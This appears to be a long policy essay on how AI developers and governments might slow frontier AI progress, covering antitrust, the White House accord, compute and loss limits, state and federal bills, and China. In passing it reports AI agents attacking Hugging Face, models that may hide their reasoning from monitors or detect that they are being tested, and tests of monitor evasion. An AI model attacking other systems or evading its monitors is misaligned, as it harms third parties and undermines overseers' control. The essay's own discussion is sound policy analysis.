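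Good intentions might not make an agreement to slow down legal. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the engineers couldn't overrule that decision.

Amodei knew about the problem. In a footnote, he suggested that companies might coordinate through government mediation or with waivers of the antitrust rules. He wanted a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety.

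On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of a larger class of customers. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements. The consumers don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They use his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

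When Stan described the case on 20 September, the consumers had filed a complaint and the court had not ruled. They may find it hard to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. The only part of the offer that Altman clearly accepted was the evaluators, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the consumers sued.

Even a weak legal case could discourage conditional commitments. A company that pauses alone hasn't agreed to anything, but if it publicly offers to slow down when its rivals do, and a rival replies that it will too, the exchange may look like a contract. A promise that would solve an assurance game is therefore legally riskier than a lone pause, even though a lone pause is harder for a company to sustain.

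Altman is right that a lot of safety work doesn't need an exemption. A company can test its models more thoroughly, admit evaluators and publish its results without asking its rivals. It can also adopt a limit by itself and hope that others choose the same one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, perhaps with the lawsuit in mind, describes OpenAI's latest proposal as something each company could adopt "individually". But companies in a prisoner's dilemma will find it very hard to make a limit last if they can't promise each other anything.

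### Is the exemption a ruse?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in reply to Amodei's essay that a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't set the rules under an antitrust waiver, the Los Angeles Times reports. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is right about the race to the bottom but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for it to slow down.

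Il Foglio describes the plan as a way for Anthropic to raise its rivals' costs by accepting evaluators voluntarily, then asking governments to impose them on everybody else. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" because both groups wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold alcohol illegally. Il Foglio adds that Anthropic plays both roles.

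The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that heavy regulation would crush new companies, and that the evaluators aren't independent. METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. METR takes no money from AI companies, but the connection is close enough that a second group of evaluators without such ties would make an agreement easier to trust.

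The effect on competition depends on the kind of limit. If companies agreed on a ceiling for capability, the leader would have to stop first while the others caught up. That would shrink the leader's advantage, which would be an odd goal for a company organising a cartel. A waiting period after each new model would delay every company by about the same amount of time, so it tends to preserve the existing order and would hurt Anthropic less than a ceiling would. Amodei has proposed both kinds of rule for a future law and would apply them only to frontier developers, which partly answers the worry about small companies.

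So the plan would help Anthropic in some versions and hurt it badly in others. But the critics have a strong case against a broad waiver. Companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could also discuss prices, and customers would struggle to find out. A waiver would be easier to defend if it covered only named safety limits, required a government official at the meetings and expired after a year or two.

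### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times, although both companies build their own models.

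Infosecurity Magazine lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to establish:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
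- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

This is a sensible way to organise safety inside one company. If the controls had worked at OpenAI in July, they might have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face. More of the important American developers have also joined the accord than joined any earlier agreement on frontier safety described here. Its members include Meta and SpaceXAI, which people planning a voluntary pause usually expect to refuse.

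But the accord doesn't limit how capable a model can become or how fast a company can improve one. A developer could set up all four layers and still double its speed. There is also no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord doesn't change any of the numbers in the payoff tables. It might still help companies in an assurance game, because each signatory has slightly more reason to expect the others to be careful.

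The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, which may be the most useful part of the accord. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that when OpenAI proposed a limit in November, Altman suggested discussing it under the accord. The government's presence might make such talks less risky legally, although the accord doesn't exempt anyone from antitrust law.

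### Why a cap on computing power limits less than it seems

Any limit has to be set on something measurable. Computing power is the obvious choice because it is a single number and lawmakers already use it. Laws in California and New York apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to OpenAI posted on 4 December, shows that a cap at that level would do little to restrain frontier developers. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These included some of the most capable models in the world. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run, even if it put no limits on its own research.

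A fixed cap on computing power allows more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from each calculation. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given model to a third every year. After two years, a training run at the cap could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computing power when the cap was set.

A single discovery can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* estimates that the methods behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, plus $2 million on the later stages. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns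 that judging these models by their total training compute underestimates what they can do, because an operation used for reasoning may add far more capability than one used for pretraining.

A cap on computing power might still slow the search for better algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power researchers had needed to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress much. But among the innovations that took significant resources, the amount needed was doubling every year, so a cap may affect future discoveries more than it would have affected past ones.

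Kaplan still thinks computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use so much of it for experiments. A limit on a company's total research computing would therefore restrain it more than a limit on any single run, but would also be harder to check. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express says that a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. The article contrasts this with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which covered tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

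### A limit on loss

Jakub Pachocki's November proposal would measure the model instead. It uses the pretrained model's *loss*, which is closely related to perplexity and also falls as predictions improve. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki shows that models have kept gaining new abilities as loss has fallen. The model behind the original ChatGPT had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. OpenAI's models began solving major open problems in mathematics at about 0.76.

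Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes a common limit that developers would not pass until they reached a definite safety milestone, such as a successor to the method now used to monitor a model, which is to read its written reasoning.

The proposal has a real advantage over a cap on computing power, because better algorithms can't get around it so easily. If an algorithm improves pretraining, the loss falls and the developer reaches the limit sooner. But the measure ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and can make a model much more capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

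| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness himself, along with the difficulty of comparing companies that use different test data.

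Kaplan has two further objections, which *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, explains in detail. A developer could easily make its loss look worse, for instance by changing how it finishes pretraining, and still get an equally good product after reinforcement learning. Customers wouldn't notice, because they don't pay for a low loss. A poor score on a capability index would be harder to fake, because the developer would have to make its product worse or lie to auditors.

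He also thinks a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. When a task rewards the wrong behaviour by mistake, heavy training strengthens that behaviour. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which is one reason to doubt the result. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where nobody can monitor it.

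Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results. These measures don't obviously favor Anthropic. Its best unreleased model scores 186.3 on the capability index, against 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model OpenAI has released, so a ceiling on that score might well stop Anthropic first. But companies would have more to argue about with four measures than with one, and a developer accused of breaking the agreement could point to whichever measure made it look best.

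### Limiting the speed-up itself

How much AI speeds up research is the measure closest to what Amodei and Pachocki fear, but also the hardest to turn into a rule. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, yet according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If an agreement had forbidden anything above double the old pace, METR couldn't have said whether Anthropic was breaking it.

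Such a dispute has already arisen. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" cross its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, but Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside the company's policy and thought Anthropic had probably crossed it already.

A waiting period avoids some of this, because evaluators inside a company can check a date much more easily than a rate of progress. If a developer produces a new generation of models every three months, Anthropic's 14-day wait adds at most about 15% to each cycle. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for everyone could add about 67% to 100%. The effect would be smaller in practice, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. The evaluators would also have to decide which models are new enough to count and which research is really safety work.

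The companies may not have long to settle these questions. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's test data, and an unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. Another improvement of the same size would lower the loss to about 0.70, a level at which Pachocki expects models to have abilities that nobody may be testing for yet.

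## Can governments change the incentives, and do the developers help them?

Steve's pact on the lake failed because Mike wouldn't sign it, so Alexander imagined a king who could punish any farmer who didn't filter. A government could do the same for AI developers, either by making the penalties for rushing larger than the gains or by setting a minimum standard for all of them. American laws do very little of this so far. The leading developers say they want stronger laws, and their lobbying and political donations are a good test of whether they mean it.

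### How large a penalty has to be

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the risk of disaster is 5% and each developer does better by going fast whatever the other does. Suppose a government now catches every developer that goes fast and imposes a penalty worth 10 points on each.

| Penalty of 10 points | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 0, 0 | −14, −5 |
| **A fast** | −5, −14 | −14.5, −14.5 |

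Being careful is now A's better choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both are careful, nobody pays the penalty, and each gets 0 instead of the −4.5 it would have got from racing. A developer can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while it keeps racing, because the rule helps it only if its rival has to obey too.

If the government catches every offender, any penalty above 9.5 points deters developers from going fast, because that is the most they can gain by it. If it catches only half, the penalty has to be above 19 points. If it catches one in ten, the penalty has to be above 95, far more than the 10 points a developer gets for winning. Fines stop working at that point, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

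Lawsuits have the same limit. Suppose a company worth $1.2 trillion, roughly the value of OpenAI or Anthropic, runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss is only $12 billion, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A court can also order a company to stop, which doesn't depend on what the company can pay. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked the court to forbid further tests of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

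A minimum safety standard can make the leading developer safer than the standard requires. In the earlier example from Armstrong's race model, the leader is 0.2 ahead, its rival's enmity is 0.5, and the leader can't hold a safety level above 0.4 without losing first place. If a law forbids anyone to go below 0.5, the leader can hold a level just under 0.7, because its rival would have to go below 0.5 to win. The chance of disaster then falls from 60% to about 30%, even though the law would have allowed 50%. But a minimum of 0.2 or less changes nothing, because neither team was going to go that low. A law that only requires what every developer already does has the same weakness.

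### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have the main American laws on frontier AI. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put most of their duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The details below come from the Californian statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and from two guides by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

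| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
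| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

These laws make a voluntary framework legally binding, since a state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework or making false statements about it. But the developer still writes the framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. None of the three states sets a level of safety that models must reach, and the Illinois auditors will check only whether a company follows its own rules.

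Fining companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. This presumably means California can't fine the company for breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy, though keeping the two documents separate may be ordinary legal caution.

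The fines are tiny for companies of this size. At the annual rate of $81 billion that Anthropic had reached by November, it takes in $1 million every six and a half minutes and $3 million in about 20 minutes. If skipping a required step let it release a model early and raise its revenue by 1% for one week, it would gain about $15.6 million, five times the largest fine. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, and New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures. Even $30 million is about three hours of Anthropic's revenue. A public accusation from a state attorney general would probably worry the company more than the fine.

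The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may be a bigger problem. If Jared Kaplan's figures for Anthropic measure computing power the way the three laws do, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside all of them. California, at least, has planned for this by requiring its technology department to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a model that escapes control, and catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused no such harm, so it would count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

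The state laws are still useful, because officials can't punish conduct they don't know about. About every three months, large developers must give officials summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. But the laws mainly inform people about the race and do little to change what a developer gains by going fast.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier AI. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough and that frontier models should have to pass technical tests before release, as aircraft do. Anthropic published a detailed framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, and either have over $500 million in AI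 revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

That summer Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions a third bill, drafted by the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. The proposals differ most in how they would stop a dangerous model.

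| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The federal government | When it is dangerous to deploy |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | When it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Amodei's November principles | A regulator | When its risk is unacceptable, or it falls short of the safety standard for its capabilities |
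| Sanders–Casar ban | A new federal department | Always, if it is superintelligent; otherwise until the department approves it |

A power to stop a model is much stronger than a fine, because a developer that can't use or sell the model loses what it was racing for. How much it deters depends on how easily the government can use it. Under Anthropic's draft, the danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping control, and no other federal agency could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Proving that a catastrophe is imminent would be very hard. A judge probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents on those grounds the day before they attacked Hugging Face.

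Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explains that the draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reports. Those are the main duties in the three state laws, including the audits Illinois requires. Anthropic had supported all three laws and wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless there was "a strong federal law".

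Critics disagreed about how bad the draft was. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan calling it "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing more than other frontier developers. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which gives officials broad power to write rules and an emergency power to shut models down. He did prefer some of Anthropic's wording on auditors, under which they would work continuously and have better access to information. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it feared the government failing to enforce them against everyone.

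Anthropic had some reason for that fear. The government had already declared it a supply chain risk after the Pentagon dispute, and in June export restrictions forced it to suspend its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, defended the court's role as protection against abuse. He also promised to revise the section on state law, and said the draft let a judge halt a model's use inside a company as well as its release. After these events, Anthropic could reasonably want a judge involved. But they don't explain why the draft requires such extreme danger before a judge can act, or why Anthropic wanted to override the states' audits.

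Six weeks later Amodei published something much stronger. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for a law:

1. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or approved outsiders would test and audit models, and a regulator could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.
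3. Developers would admit embedded evaluators.
4. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, or longer if the regulator decided so.
5. Models would have to meet safety and security standards that rose with their capabilities.

Amodei also wrote that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could go further in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. The fifth principle is the kind of minimum standard that helps in Armstrong's model, as long as officials set it above what the least careful developer already does. Mowshowitz likes most of the principles but doubts that risk reports and audits will be effective, because a company like xAI or Meta could meet the requirements on paper. Principles are also easier to publish than a bill, so the best evidence of Anthropic's intentions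 will be whether its revised draft includes them.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a person who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison. A company could be forced to dissolve, a penalty that Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Prison solves the problem that a company can't pay a large enough fine. The bill's weakness is its definition of superintelligence, which includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Amodei already describes AI as surpassing people in one domain after another, so a court might decide that the ban covers models on sale today. A law that is unclear about what it forbids is harder to pass and to enforce, though supporters may welcome a ban that broad. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)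 gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, though several people at AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

### Money in Washington and in elections

Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. The filings list the topics the companies lobbied on, but not what they asked for. Anthropic's topics included export controls, and OpenAI's included safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

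Election spending is larger and easier to interpret. Two groups fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, the fund that Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched in 2025, wants a single, lighter national approach. Brockman and his wife have given it $25 million. Public First wants stricter oversight. Anthropic pledged it $20 million in February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Anthropic later provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First's political arm.

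Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and both companies stress that the groups are independent of them. But the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) notes that OpenAI's policy chief reportedly helped to conceive Leading the Future. It reports that Public First's side also received millions of dollars from undisclosed donors, which is awkward for a group that wants AI companies to be more open.

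NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent over $63 million and 10 of its 17 candidates won, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 won. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its most famous victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, in a Democratic primary. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", but Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

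Other developers' money mostly went to the opposing side or had broader aims. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections, then took back $25 million of it. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, spent more than $445 million on the election, far more than both AI groups, but reports don't link that spending to any position on AI safety.

Brockman seems to have had second thoughts as well. In September he backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements the same month. He may have changed his mind about regulation, or only about a group that was becoming unpopular with voters.

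### Audits and state law

OpenAI's record on audits is mixed. It endorsed the Illinois law, the first to require them, and called it one of the strongest of its kind, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company also supports the audits in the FRONTIER Act, though not the whole bill. But OpenAI objected when the Massachusetts Senate proposed something stricter, as Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, and Bores accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat the proposal.

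A Massachusetts proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of their models every four months. Illinois requires a yearly audit of whether a company has followed its own framework. Anthropic broke with Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The Massachusetts House passed a version of the bill without the evaluation requirement, and the two chambers have been negotiating since July. The bill dies if they don't agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). OpenAI and Google could show that they want binding rules by asking the House to accept the evaluation requirement.

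Anthropic has the better record on state laws, but it isn't perfect. In 2025 Amodei opposed a Republican plan for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and proposed a national transparency standard instead, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. At the time, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warned in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that his reasonable tone could lead to a weak, industry-written federal law that displaced stronger state laws. Anthropic's leaked draft was stronger than the disclosure rules they had in mind, but it justified much of their worry.

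Anthropic has been more willing than OpenAI to support rules that would also bind its rivals, though OpenAI is more willing than it was a year ago. This difference matters more than most differences between their products, because a law can make every developer more careful, including those that would never copy Anthropic voluntarily.

Buying Claude is a very inefficient way to support such a law, though. Anthropic's $40 million or so for Public First is about 0.12% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, so a $20 subscription contributes about two cents. Someone who wants regulation would do much more by giving the $20 to a campaign for it, and could also oppose Anthropic when it asks for a weaker law.

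### If China doesn't slow down

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's objection that China won't pause applies to laws as well as to voluntary pauses. How serious it is depends on how much a law slows American developers and how far ahead they are. If a 90-day waiting period halved the speed of American progress while Chinese developers kept up the old American pace, a lead of 6 to 12 months would last one to two years. That is about as much extra time as Amodei thinks researchers need. To slow down for longer, America would need an agreement with China.

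The first reactions to Amodei's September essay were discouraging. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global decisions about the technology. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei wants America to seek China's cooperation on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The controls help create the lead that would let America slow down without falling behind, but Chinese officials may see little point in protecting a lead that depends partly on restricting China.

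The two governments have still agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the White House took steps to set it up during a Chinese state visit in September. The hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI's attack for a deliberate attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the nuclear test ban. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both into wanting more than a hotline, and so far nothing comparable has happened with AI.

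An agreement to slow down would also need verification. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated how hard this kind of arms control would be, since it would have to include several developers in several countries. Inspectors would first have to find the large data centres. This is the easier part, because the centres use enormous amounts of electricity and only a few companies can make the chips. Inspectors would then have to work out what the chips were doing. For example, a developer could save copies of a model at regular points in its training and let inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen stretches to check that the declared training produced the model. No country would want another's inspectors to see its best methods, so the inspections would need secure equipment that all of them trusted.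 Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared chips.

The inspectors wouldn't have to be perfect. If they had a 20% chance each month of finding a secret project (an invented figure), they would have about a 49% chance of finding it in time if it needed three months to gain a dangerous advantage, and about a 74% chance if it needed six. Verification therefore gets harder as AI speeds up, because inspectors would have less time to catch a cheat.

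### Limits that rivals have accepted

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of competing countries and companies accepting limits on a dangerous product. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation for years but backed international limits in 1986. It was developing substitutes, and limits on every producer would stop competitors from underselling them with cheap CFCs.

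Countries had good reasons to join too. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, so holding out meant losing customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, later, money to help them do it. The treaty took effect once 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so no single country had a veto. Eventually every country in the United Nations joined.

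AI is harder to restrict than CFCs were, for several reasons. The capabilities that make a powerful AI dangerous are largely the ones that make it valuable, whereas a refrigerator works just as well with another gas. OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing except AI, while CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business. Armies may fear losing a war without AI, but they had no such fear about CFCs. A secret training run also can't be detected by measuring the atmosphere, as cheating on the ozone treaty can. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

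The treaty's trade rules might be easier to copy. Advanced chips come from even fewer producers than CFCs did, so countries that joined an AI agreement could sell chips only to members that accepted inspections. America uses its chip controls to keep China behind. If it offered to relax them in return for inspections and a shared limit, China would have something to gain by slowing down, though America would have to give up part of its lead.
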